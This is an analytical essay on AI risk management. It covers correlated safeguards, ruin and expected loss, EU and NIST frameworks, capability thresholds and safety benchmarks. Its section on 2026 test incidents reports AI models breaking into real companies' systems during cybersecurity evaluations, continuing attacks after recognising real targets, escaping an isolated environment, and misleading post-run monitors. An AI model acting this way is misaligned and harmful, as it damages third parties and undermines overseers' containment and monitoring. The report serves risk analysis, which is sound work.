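Many organizations use a ranking to decide which safeguards to buy, starting at the top and stopping when the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems*, argues that this does not produce the greatest benefit when the safeguards' effects are uncertain and correlated. He says business risk matrices have this fault, as do scoring systems for terrorism, environmental risk and computer security.

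Suppose a developer can afford two of three safeguards. X and Y rely on the same detection method, which has a 50% chance of working. Each would save $100 million next year if the method works and nothing if it does not. Z relies on a different method with an independent 50% chance of working, and would save $90 million if it works. A ranking by expected saving puts X and Y first, at $50 million each, and Z last, at $45 million. But X and Y together have a 50% chance of saving nothing. Choosing X and Z instead cuts that chance to 25% and lowers the expected saving only from $100 million to $95 million.

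A board that cared only about expected loss would still choose X and Y, because expected savings add up whatever their correlation. The example therefore matters most to a company that a bad year could bankrupt. Even for minimizing expected loss, ranking can fail when safeguards overlap. Two filters that each block 90% of misuse attempts together let through 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attempts, in which case the second filter adds no protection.

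Similarly, Moriarty (2001) argues in *Portfolio risk reduction* that combining the best individual resource exploration projects usually does not give the least uncertain portfolio. Cox recommends comparing whole portfolios of safeguards instead of ranking individual safeguards. This requires much more information, since 20 safeguards form 190 pairs whose effects might be correlated.

### The test incidents of 2026

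In 2026, AI developers had incidents with shared causes when their models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests involving the same contractor, Irregular. In these tests, a model tries to find hidden information by attacking a simulated company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, all during tests that used Irregular's environments. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta models also compromised real systems in Irregular's tests. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026).

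The main common cause in the first-hand accounts is a mistake in the test setup. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) both say that this mistake let their models reach the internet, although the instructions told the models that they had no access. Both companies also ran their models with reduced safeguards, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

The accounts differ on how much else the incidents had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the incidents its customers disclosed came from one underlying issue in a single test scenario, where a fictional company's name matched a real web domain. Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios, models and victims, and reports a matching name in only one. Changing the name would therefore have prevented some of the break-ins, but closing the open connection, a broader cause, would probably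 have prevented all of those in Irregular's tests.

It would not have prevented other incidents that summer. OpenAI says the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in a test where models went beyond their permitted targets. In the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) notes that Irregular had no part in that attack. A single row for "models escaping from tests" would leave out these differences, while listing each incident in its own row would not show that several involved the same contractor.

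The models' behaviour was another common factor. After finding a fourth incident from Irregular's tests, Anthropic concluded that its models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and acted recklessly to complete their tasks. One model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but another continued even though it had identified a real company.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that for many tests it had also relied largely on a "single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Adding a monitor helps less if both safeguards can fail for the same reason. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the most worrying incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its new live monitors,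 which can block actions during a run, reliably caught such behaviour.

In its first review, Anthropic found these break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, but developers run so many tests that rare failures add up. Four of the six runs attacked the same organization in the same scenario, so they were not independent. No developer could have learned the extent of the problem from its own register, which did not list the contractor's other customers. The harm was far smaller than in risk D, so the incidents are evidence of how failures can be connected, not of how likely a catastrophe is.

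### Accepting the total

A developer that knows how its risks are connected still has to decide how much total risk to accept. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage severe risks, tend to judge risks individually. The frameworks often omit, or only imply, how to combine the risks or what total would be acceptable. A developer could accept ten risks at 0.5% a year each without anyone deciding whether to accept the nearly 5% annual chance that at least one will happen.

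Other industries have rules for judging risks together, but they don't transfer easily to AI. Some add up weighted scores. Another approach, called "globally at least equivalent", accepts a risk if the organization has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Both need a common measure, which is hard to define for AI because the risks range from financial losses and deaths to discrimination and the erosion of trust. Ziosi and colleagues say it is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. A developer could adopt that as a minimum rule without a common measure, but would still need a limit on the combined total of smaller risks.

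### Modelling the connections

A dependency map is the simplest remedy. The company lists the suppliers, software, staff and safeguards that each row depends on, then looks for any that appear in several rows. To do this, it has to know how its operations work but doesn't have to estimate probabilities. A developer could have used a map to see that many of its tests depended on Irregular and on one network setting, but not to learn that the setting was wrong or how likely such a mistake was.

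A fault tree works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and combines their probabilities. Suppose a model can cause harm during a test only if containment and monitoring both fail, each with a 1% probability. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. A common-cause term accounts for failures that share a cause. If a shared cause produces a tenth of each safeguard's failures, the chance of both failing is 0.1% + (0.9%)², or about 0.11%, which is about eleven times as high. A third safeguard exposed to the same cause would barely help, because the 0.1% chance of the shared cause disabling every safeguard would remain.

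The analyst needs the probability of each fault and the share of faults that come from common causes. Engineers can estimate that share for pumps and valves from the failure records of many similar machines. AI developers have few comparable records, and Ziosi and colleagues list capturing such connections with limited data as an open problem.

The company could also simulate all its risks at once, which requires a distribution for each risk and a rule for how they move together. The correlations between risks don't fully determine that rule. The table shows four possible relationships among the 50 risks, all with the same expected loss and the same heat map. The two middle rows also have the same correlation between any two risks, about 0.19.

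| How the 50 risks are related | Chance of any loss in a year | Chance of losing $500 million or more | Chance of losing $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 39.5% | 0.015% | almost zero |
| One safeguard with a 5% chance of failing | 5.0% | 4.9% | almost zero |
| A shared trigger with a 0.19% chance, plus independent causes | 33.5% | 0.20% | 0.19% |
| One trigger for every loss | 1% | 1% | 1% |

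Past losses are a poor guide to which row is correct. In the third row, the shared trigger has a 98% chance of not occurring in ten years, so the company's records would almost certainly contain no sign of it. Experts could estimate the trigger's probability instead, but it is hard to judge the probability of an event that has never happened. Joint simulation is therefore most useful when the company runs it under several assumptions about dependence and shows the board how far the results differ.

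The company can calculate the limits of that range without knowing how the risks depend on each other. The 50 risks cause an average of half a loss a year, so the chance of five or more losses in one year, totaling at least $500 million, is between zero and 10%. The chance of all 50, totaling $5 billion, is between zero and 1%. If a $5 billion loss would bankrupt the company, the board should ask for evidence that no single event or failed safeguard could cause all 50 losses. The cheapest way to start gathering that evidence is to map the dependencies between the risks.

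## Whether expected loss can represent ruin and irreversible harm

Cox tests a matrix by checking whether it ranks risks in order of expected loss. By that standard, a 0.5% chance of losing $500 billion is as bad as a certain loss of $2.5 billion. A company that could pay $2.5 billion but not $500 billion would consider the first risk worse, because the larger loss would ruin it, leaving it unable to continue or recover. Some critics argue that an average such as expected loss cannot represent ruin at all.

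### Repeated exposure

A small annual chance of ruin grows large over enough years. A company survives n years only if it avoids ruin every year. If the annual probability is p and the years are independent, the chance of ruin within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Risk D, the catastrophic misuse of a model, would bankrupt the invented AI developer and has a probability of 0.5% a year. The developer's chance of ruin from this risk is therefore 9.5% over 20 years and 39% over 100.

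Expected loss can make ruin look better than a harm the developer survives. If the developer could pay for each $500 billion catastrophe and carry on, it would average half a catastrophe per century, for an expected loss of $250 billion. If the first catastrophe ends the developer, there cannot be a second, so the expected loss is the 39% chance of a catastrophe that century times $500 billion, or about $197 billion. This total is lower because it leaves out everything the developer would have done afterwards. An analyst can add the value of that lost future, but nobody agrees on that value for a whole society.

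The 39% figure also depends on the annual risk staying constant. If better safeguards halved that risk every year, the total risk over all future years would stay below 1% (0.5% + 0.25% + 0.125% and so on). Ruin is nearly certain in the long run only if the annual risk does not shrink fast enough.

### A gamble that grows on average

The physicist Ole Peters uses a coin toss to show how an average can mislead a single player. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), a player's wealth rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one player who keeps going will get about as many tails as heads, and each pair multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In the long run she loses about 5% a round, because √0.9 is about 0.95.

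Suppose four players start with $100 each, and each gets a different one of the four possible results of two tosses. They finish with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average rises to $110.25, but three of the four lose money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000, but the median player has 52 cents and only about 14% of players are ahead. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) attributes the rising average to a few players whose wealth grows exponentially.

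A process is non-ergodic when the average over many parallel cases differs from what happens to one case over time. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, object to using the parallel average because a decision-maker has no parallel cases to draw on. They propose judging a gamble by how fast it makes wealth grow over time. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem In Economics*, adds that Pascal and Fermat, who made expected value central to the study of chance, wanted a fair way to value people's prospects and were not giving gambling advice.

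Whether the player's wealth grows depends on how much she stakes as well as on the odds. If she staked only a quarter of her wealth on the same coin each round, she would gain 12.5% or lose 10%, and her wealth would grow by about 0.6% a round in the long run.

Ruin is harsher than this gamble, since Peters's player always has something left and could in principle recover. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) also warns that the example does not generalize to real complex systems. The example shows that the two averages can differ, but the developer cannot use it to work out how much they differ for risk D.

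### The economists' reply

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) criticized Peters's case against mainstream economics in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. Economists already have a reason to refuse the coin toss. Expected utility theory averages how much each outcome matters to a person, which need not be proportional to the money. A common utility function is the logarithm of wealth, which makes halving someone's wealth as bad as doubling it is good. The average change in the logarithm is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = −0.053 a round, so a person with this utility function declines the toss.

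This is the same number as Peters's long-run growth rate. Peters and Gell-Mann derive the logarithm from the way wealth multiplies, while economists treat it as one possible description of someone's preferences. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* objects that the economists' theory also allows preferences that lead people to accept the gamble and go broke. That is true, but the dispute is about where the logarithm comes from. A risk register that reports expected loss averages plain dollars, which neither side would do when a loss could take most of someone's wealth.

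The choice of utility curve matters greatly when wealth could fall close to zero. Suppose the developer's founder has all her wealth in the company, $50 billion, and faces a 0.5% chance of losing 99% of it. The expected loss is about $250 million, but with logarithmic utility she would pay up to $1.1 billion to remove the risk. If the loss would leave her with only 0.01% of her wealth, she would pay up to $2.2 billion. If it would leave her with nothing, her utility would be minus infinity, and she would give up almost everything to avoid any chance of it. Expected utility can therefore penalize ruin, but the size of the penalty depends on an assumption about the worst outcome.

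### Ruin for a company and ruin for a society

Bankruptcy is ruin for a company's owners but not for the society around it. Creditors take what is left, customers move to competitors and staff find other jobs. An economy has thousands of companies, so its overall result is close to their average, and it can benefit when individual companies take risks that might bankrupt them.

Society would also survive risk D, although the deaths would be irreversible for the victims. A government could still reasonably use expected loss to compare D with other disasters on that scale. It could not reasonably do so for an event that ended civilization, because nobody would be left to recover and there would be no other societies to average over.

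### The precautionary argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that if an action might cause irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, its supporters must show with near certainty that it is safe. For local harm, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because people elsewhere can learn from a failure in one place how to avoid it.

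"The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) measures harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Its expected loss is therefore also infinite at any probability above zero, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. Waiting for evidence does not help, because the evidence would arrive only with the catastrophe. The paper recommends asking whether harm could spread, which analysts can judge from the connections in a system without calculating a probability.

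Their examples are nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They would leave small amounts of nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis because its accidents are local and well studied. They would severely limit the crops because these can cross-breed with wild plants and farmers grow them over huge areas.

A common objection is that this principle would forbid everything, since nothing is completely safe and people risk their lives crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues answer that one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else's. That is a good answer for everyday risks, but their rule still needs a minimum probability. They say people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as inevitable, but they treat some natural risks as having practically zero probability. A risk of one in a billion a year adds up to one in ten million over a century. Somebody has to decide whether that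 risk counts as genuine, and treating the harm as infinite doesn't help them decide.

Treating ruin as infinite harm gives no guidance when inaction could also cause ruin. Suppose that releasing a model has a 0.5% chance of ending civilization, but withholding it leaves a 0.6% chance that civilization ends in a pandemic the model would have helped to stop. Both choices have infinite expected harm, so expected harm cannot rank them, although comparing the probabilities favours release. Taleb and colleagues reject the claim that modified crops are needed to prevent famine, likening it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and point out that hunger has other remedies. Their reply works when the harm from inaction is local and there is a safer alternative, but not when inaction could also be ruinous.

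They do say that a measure against one threat can create another, and that removing the source of a danger is often wiser than adding a new intervention. For a developer, that would favour not building a dangerous capability over building it with a defence. This is a sensible default, but it still requires judging which course is more likely to end badly.

### Weitzman's theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman was less worried about modified crops than about climate change because, he reasoned, nature had already tried countless mutations without producing a plant that took over. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he reached an infinite result without assuming that any loss is infinite.

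Weitzman calculated how much people today should give up for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. The unit is worth more if people are poor then. With the degree of risk aversion he uses in his examples, its value is proportional to the inverse square of consumption, so it is worth 10,000 times as much to people living on 1% of today's consumption as to people today.

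If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of known width, extreme poverty is so improbable that the average value of an extra unit of consumption stays finite. But analysts have to estimate the width from limited data, and allowing for the possibility that the true curve is much wider than it looks gives the distribution a heavy tail. Each fall of one unit in log consumption then multiplies the value of the extra unit by about 7.4, while the probability shrinks by an ever smaller proportion. Eventually the value rises faster than the probability falls, so the average is infinite. More data push that point further out, but no finite amount removes it. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Unlike the infinite averages that are possible in an open severity band, this one doesn't require unlimited losses, since people cannot lose more than all their consumption.

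A modeller can avoid the infinity by cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on where they cut it. Weitzman ties his cut to how highly a society values its survival. He finds that a society valuing survival at 1,000 times its consumption would give up about 83% of consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. His formula gives 33% if the value is 100 times consumption and 98% if it is 10,000 times. Multiplying the probability by the consumption lost gives an expected loss of only 0.5% of consumption.

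Weitzman did not want to abandon cost-benefit analysis. He asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and admitted he did not know the full answer. He also made an exception for risks that can damage only a small part of what a person or society has, which would cover most bankruptcies.

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) argues that the theorem needs two strong assumptions. The harm must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of such low consumption must fall slowly enough. Under the first assumption, society would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of impact, which is absurd. Nordhaus would treat extinction as extremely but not infinitely bad, which is reasonable but leaves open how bad it is.

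For the second assumption, he studied falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated a Pareto exponent of about 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4, give or take 0.75, for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that the tail was too thin for the theorem, since an exponent of 3 would require a risk aversion of at least 4. That requirement looks too high by one, because he measured the exponent from cumulative probabilities, and on that definition risk aversion only has to be at least as large as the exponent. Weitzman's risk aversion of 2 is then within the margin of error for the worst falls. The countries in the data could also get trade and aid from the rest of the world, which would not be possible in a global collapse.

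*Testing the dismal theorem* applied a statistical test to three models of climate and the economy. Two models did not support the theorem, but the third did when it gave enough weight to the distant future.

Nordhaus's most useful point for a risk manager is that the theorem leaves out policies. If no available measure could stop the largest asteroids, they don't affect which measure to buy, however much they add to expected harm. He suggests checking whether a decision changes as the analysis includes rarer events. A planner might require buildings to stand 100 metres from a fault because of the worst earthquake in a century. If the distance hardly changes for the worst earthquake in 1,000 or 10,000 years, she can stop there. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, she cannot safely leave out rarer earthquakes. A developer could likewise check whether its choice of safeguards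 changes as it considers rarer events. The published version of his work, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

### The value of keeping options open

Irreversibility can matter even to someone who cares only about expected loss. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could develop now or later but could not restore to wilderness. If people may learn more about the land's value, waiting has an extra benefit, because they can use what they learn before deciding whether to develop it. This benefit is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

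A developer faces a similar choice when it considers publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, since it cannot recall the copies. Suppose publication would bring $200 million in benefits, with a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability that leads to $1.5 billion of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of $200 million − $150 million = $50 million, so it looks better than never publishing. Waiting a year for tests would reduce the benefits to $160 million. If the tests reliably reveal the danger, the company publishes only in the 90% of cases where the model is safe, for an expected value of $144 million. If the tests catch only half of dangerous models, waiting is still worth $77 million. A risk register that compares only publishing now with never publishing would leave out waiting, which has the highest expected value in both cases.

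The result depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assume the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. If the model's developer can discover the danger only by letting people use the model, it learns nothing by waiting a year. It would do better to offer access that it can later withdraw, by running the model on its own servers. Waiting is also worth less if a competitor will publish a similar model anyway.

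Precautions can be irreversible too. Weitzman notes that a society may regret emitting greenhouse gases it cannot remove, but may also regret huge investments in clean energy that turn out to be partly unnecessary. Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, which is often, but not always, the more cautious one.

### What a register should record separately

A likelihood rating, an impact rating and an expected loss all leave out how long the exposure lasts and whether anyone can recover. Even a measure of the worst 1% of years describes only one period. The table adds the length of exposure and the possibility of recovery to the developer's register. Its last row is an invented extreme form of misuse with a 0.01% annual probability. The table's probabilities assume the annual risk stays constant.

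| Risk | Chance in 1 year | Chance in 20 years | Does the company recover? | Does society recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Service outage | 60% | almost 100% | yes | yes |
| B. Data breach | 15% | 96% | yes | yes |
| C. Copyright settlement | 30% | 99.9% | yes | yes |
| D. Catastrophic misuse | 0.5% | 9.5% | no | yes, but not the victims |
| Misuse that ends civilization | 0.01% | 0.2% | no | no |

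The period over which risk is estimated should match how long the exposure lasts. If the company offers a model through its own servers and retires it after two years, a 0.5% annual risk adds up to about 1%. If it publishes the weights, people can use the model indefinitely, and the company cannot end the exposure by closing an account. The register should therefore also record whether the company can reverse the decision that creates the risk, separately from whether anyone can reverse the harm.

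With a cumulative figure, a board can also set a limit that it cannot evade by approving risk one year at a time. Keeping the chance of an irrecoverable event below 1% over a century requires an average annual probability of about 0.01%. Accepting 0.5% for a single year would use half of the century's allowance.

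## How AI laws, standards and developers score risk

A limit on the chance of an irrecoverable event works only if somebody states that chance. European rules for the most capable AI models require developers to estimate it but allow them to do so in words instead of numbers. Most developers decide whether to release a model by testing what it can do, without stating how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

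### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the potential for serious harm on a large scale. These developers can show that they meet those duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted in 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

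Measure 3.4 of the Code requires developers to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. They must use methods that are at least state of the art, but they can express the result in any adequate format, such as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. One of its examples is the matrix entry "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high". The table shows how the invented AI developer could report risk D, the catastrophic misuse of a model, and a much smaller risk.

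| Format | Risk D: 0.5% chance of losing $500 billion | 0.5% chance of losing $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Score in words | critical | critical |
| Matrix in words | unlikely × high | unlikely × high |
| Matrix with the developer's own bands | under 1% × over $1 billion | under 1% × over $1 billion |
| Probability distribution | 99.5% no loss, 0.5% $500 billion | 99.5% no loss, 0.5% $2 billion |

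Only the distribution, among these formats, separates the two risks. Numerical bands that increase tenfold would too, but the Code does not require them. A regulator would find it hard to reject a matrix that uses words instead of numbers when the Code gives one as an example.

Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code, later led the research on open problems in AI risk management. She and her colleagues point out that developers lack specific guidance on how to present these estimates so that they help decisions and still show uncertainty and the many routes to harm. If every developer had to give a full probability distribution, the smooth curve for risk D would look better supported than it is. A developer could instead give a range beside the word, such as "unlikely (0.05% to 5% a year)".

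### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, developers must decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, normally by defining tiers, which are measurable levels of what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. A tier can also include an estimate of risk, but it doesn't have to. So although developers must consider their probability estimate when deciding whether to release a model, they never have to say what probability would be too high.

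The Code also requires the developer to judge the model's overall risk, which many risk registers omit, but it gives no method for combining the separate risks. If the developer finds the risks unacceptable, it cannot proceed until it has reduced them.

The developer must add a safety margin to its tiers to allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a tier begins at 80% on a test of dangerous skills. If earlier tests understated models' abilities by up to 10 points, and later improvements could add 15, the developer should act once a model scores 55%, so a model that scores 60% has already passed the point for action.

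The Code does not set the size of the margin, and Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave the margin out. A margin also keeps the sharp cutoff that causes problems in a matrix, so a model that scores 54% and one that scores 56% would still get different treatment.

### What NIST and ISO add

General standards for AI give less direction on scoring. NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, but lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate. According to Ziosi and colleagues, organizations that follow it should specify why they are building a system, who it affects and where people will use it. This suits a system with one purpose, such as loan-screening software, because the bank can count the applicants and estimate how many it will wrongly refuse. It is harder to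 apply to a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses, because little can be learned about the likelihood of harm in one use from the likelihood in another.

ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard on managing AI risk, also mainly addresses systems with narrow purposes. It has the same broad structure as ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under Guide 51's definition, the developer has to count the deaths from risk D even if its only objective is profit.

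None of this requires a company to put a risk in a single cell of a matrix. IEC 31010, a related standard on risk assessment techniques, allows more than one value for each risk and recommends a format that suits the risk.

### Thresholds based on what a model can do

Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of the matrix. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model whose abilities were far enough below the threshold, or one that had passed it if the required safeguards were in place. Neither condition required the company to estimate how likely harm was.

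The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. One of its thresholds is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The policy recommends that any developer whose model reaches this threshold make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this industry-wide recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

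A "significant" increase could be almost any size, because the policy sets neither a starting probability nor a minimum change. Doubling a chance of one in 100,000 adds one in 100,000, while doubling a chance of 1% adds a percentage point. The policy does use numbers for some abilities, but they measure what a model can do, not the harm that might follow. For example, the threshold for automated AI research is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than about five times the cost, or if they seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

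*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of 12 companies and found that other developers use similar thresholds. OpenAI had "High" and "Critical" levels. One of its thresholds for self-improving AI was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI defined severe harm in deaths and dollars but did not say what chance of it would be acceptable. Google DeepMind linked its critical capability levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

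### The case for thresholds

The matrix's worst fault is that it gives rare catastrophes low scores. A threshold avoids this because crossing it triggers the same safeguards however unlikely the catastrophe seems.

The evidence for a threshold is also easier to check. Estimates of D's probability could reasonably differ by a factor of 100, but two laboratories can run the same test on the same model. A model that cannot help with any step of making a weapon adds almost nothing to that risk, however many people want to misuse it. Stelling and colleagues add that AI abilities may improve before safeguards exist, and that some harms would be irreversible, so developers cannot rely on learning from accidents. A rule that specifies safeguards in advance helps with both problems.

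These arguments are strongest while a model is clearly below the threshold. Above the threshold, the risk depends on things it does not measure. Suppose ten groups a year seriously try to use the developer's model for an attack, the safeguards fail against 5% of them, and 1% of those who get help succeed. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 10 × 5% × 1% = 0.5% a year. If the model becomes popular and 40 groups try, the chance rises to about 2%, even though its abilities have not changed. Nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers' abilities.

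The developer also has to decide how good its safeguards must be. If it allows them to fail against 5% of attackers, it accepts more risk than if it allows only 0.1%, even if it never states a figure. Without a stated figure, critics have nothing specific to dispute and cannot easily see when the company has relaxed its standards.

Some policies made the standard depend on competitors. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another company had already developed the same ability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If ten companies each accept an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual risk on this reasoning, together they add about one percentage point. The 2026 version presents catastrophic risk as a problem for the whole industry and recommends that outside bodies decide whether developers'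 safety arguments are adequate.

### Developers that rate likelihood

At least two companies rate the likelihood and severity of different harms. One of them, Cohere, uses labels from "low" to "very high". Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere the highest mark for deciding which risks to address first, but the lowest mark overall.

NVIDIA defines risk as "likelihood x severity x observability". The third rating adds another arbitrary scale to the product. Suppose the invented developer rated observability from 1 to 5, with 5 for the harms that are hardest to notice. Risk D would score at most 25, so the data breach would outrank it with an observability rating of 3 and a score of 27, however hard D was to notice. The rating may also count the same problem twice, since a harm that nobody notices often becomes more severe.

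Naver, a South Korean technology company, evaluates its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. Repeating the evaluations catches gradual progress that a single test before release would miss, but it doesn't provide a probability of harm.

### What "very low" tells a reader

Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, and some also publish separate risk reports. In these documents, developers often sum up a risk in words such as "low" or "very low". Such a rating shows that the developer has considered the risk and probably thinks it acceptable. A change from "very low" to "low" in the next report shows that the developer thinks the risk has grown.

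The reader does not learn how large the risk is. A developer could call either a 1% chance or a one-in-a-million chance of risk D "very low", but the expected loss would be $5 billion a year in the first case and $500,000 in the second. Judging by the experiments on probability words, readers are unlikely to guess the number the developer meant.

A "low" rating may be unclear because it could refer to the probability of a catastrophe, the expected harm, or the amount that the model adds to existing risks. OpenAI's "High" describes a model's capability, though readers could mistake it for a rating of risk. A model with High capability and strong safeguards could be safer than a less capable one with none.

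The Code of Practice requires developers to include some of the missing information in their reports to the EU's AI Office. They must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. This avoids the common confusion about which safeguards a rating assumes. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold. A rating of "very low while only 1,000 vetted customers have access" is more useful than "very low" because an outsider can check whether the condition still applies.

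Readers also depend on the developer's honesty. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that assess the overall risk from its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes them for increasing transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. An outside reviewer can examine the evidence, but will struggle to say that "very low" is wrong unless the developer defines the term.

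### An assessment of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the safety organization SaferAI, first posted their assessment in December 2025. They scored each company's published framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it assigns responsibility for them, and each of these four areas had equal weight.

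The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. A company that matched the highest score any company achieved on each criterion would score only 51% overall.

The companies did especially badly on risk tolerance, the amount of risk they are willing to accept. Meta had the highest score, 22%, for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent. None of the 12 stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Meta, OpenAI and Magic each scored 10% on that criterion, Meta for hoping to quantify risks and the other two for giving some figures for severe harm. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking more than 99% of attempts to get around them.

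A complete statement of tolerance could be as short as "no more than a 0.1% chance a year of causing over 1,000 deaths". A company would have trouble proving that it met this limit, but outsiders could at least argue about whether the limit was right. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the US regulator, rather than the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

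The ranking of companies is less reliable than the finding about tolerance, which anyone can verify by checking whether a document contains a maximum probability of harm. The scores cover what companies promise in writing, which may be better or worse than what they do. A company could also score well for having a threshold, even one that is much too high. SaferAI researchers helped develop the ideal they measured companies against, and SaferAI had helped third-placed G42 write its framework. The assessment predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, but the new policy's thresholds still do not include a maximum probability of harm.

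Vague policies may also give developers a legal advantage. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking them. A promise to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder for a court to enforce than a promise to keep it below 0.1%.

### Severity in safety benchmarks

Developers often test models with safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Benchmarks could provide evidence about either the likelihood or the severity of harm, but 79% of the 210 reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the levels with earlier research, industry standards or policies on AI use. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and treat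 the counts as rough indications.

A pass rate can give very different risks the same score, much as a matrix cell does. A model that fails one question in 100 gets the same score whether the failure was a rude joke or working instructions for a weapon. Severity grades help only if someone explains how far apart they are. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues asked experts to weight severity levels of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and used weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The top level therefore counted ten times as much as level 1, rather than three times as the level numbers would suggest.

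A failure rate isn't the probability of harm either, because it leaves out how often people make dangerous requests. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. They tested this on Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, which refused between 81% and 98% of requests in four categories. By their formula, exposure was about 800 times as high for sexual content as for self-harm. The paper's table lists violence as the highest exposure, but its refusal rates and frequencies give a higher figure for sexual content, so two of the printed results appear to be wrong.

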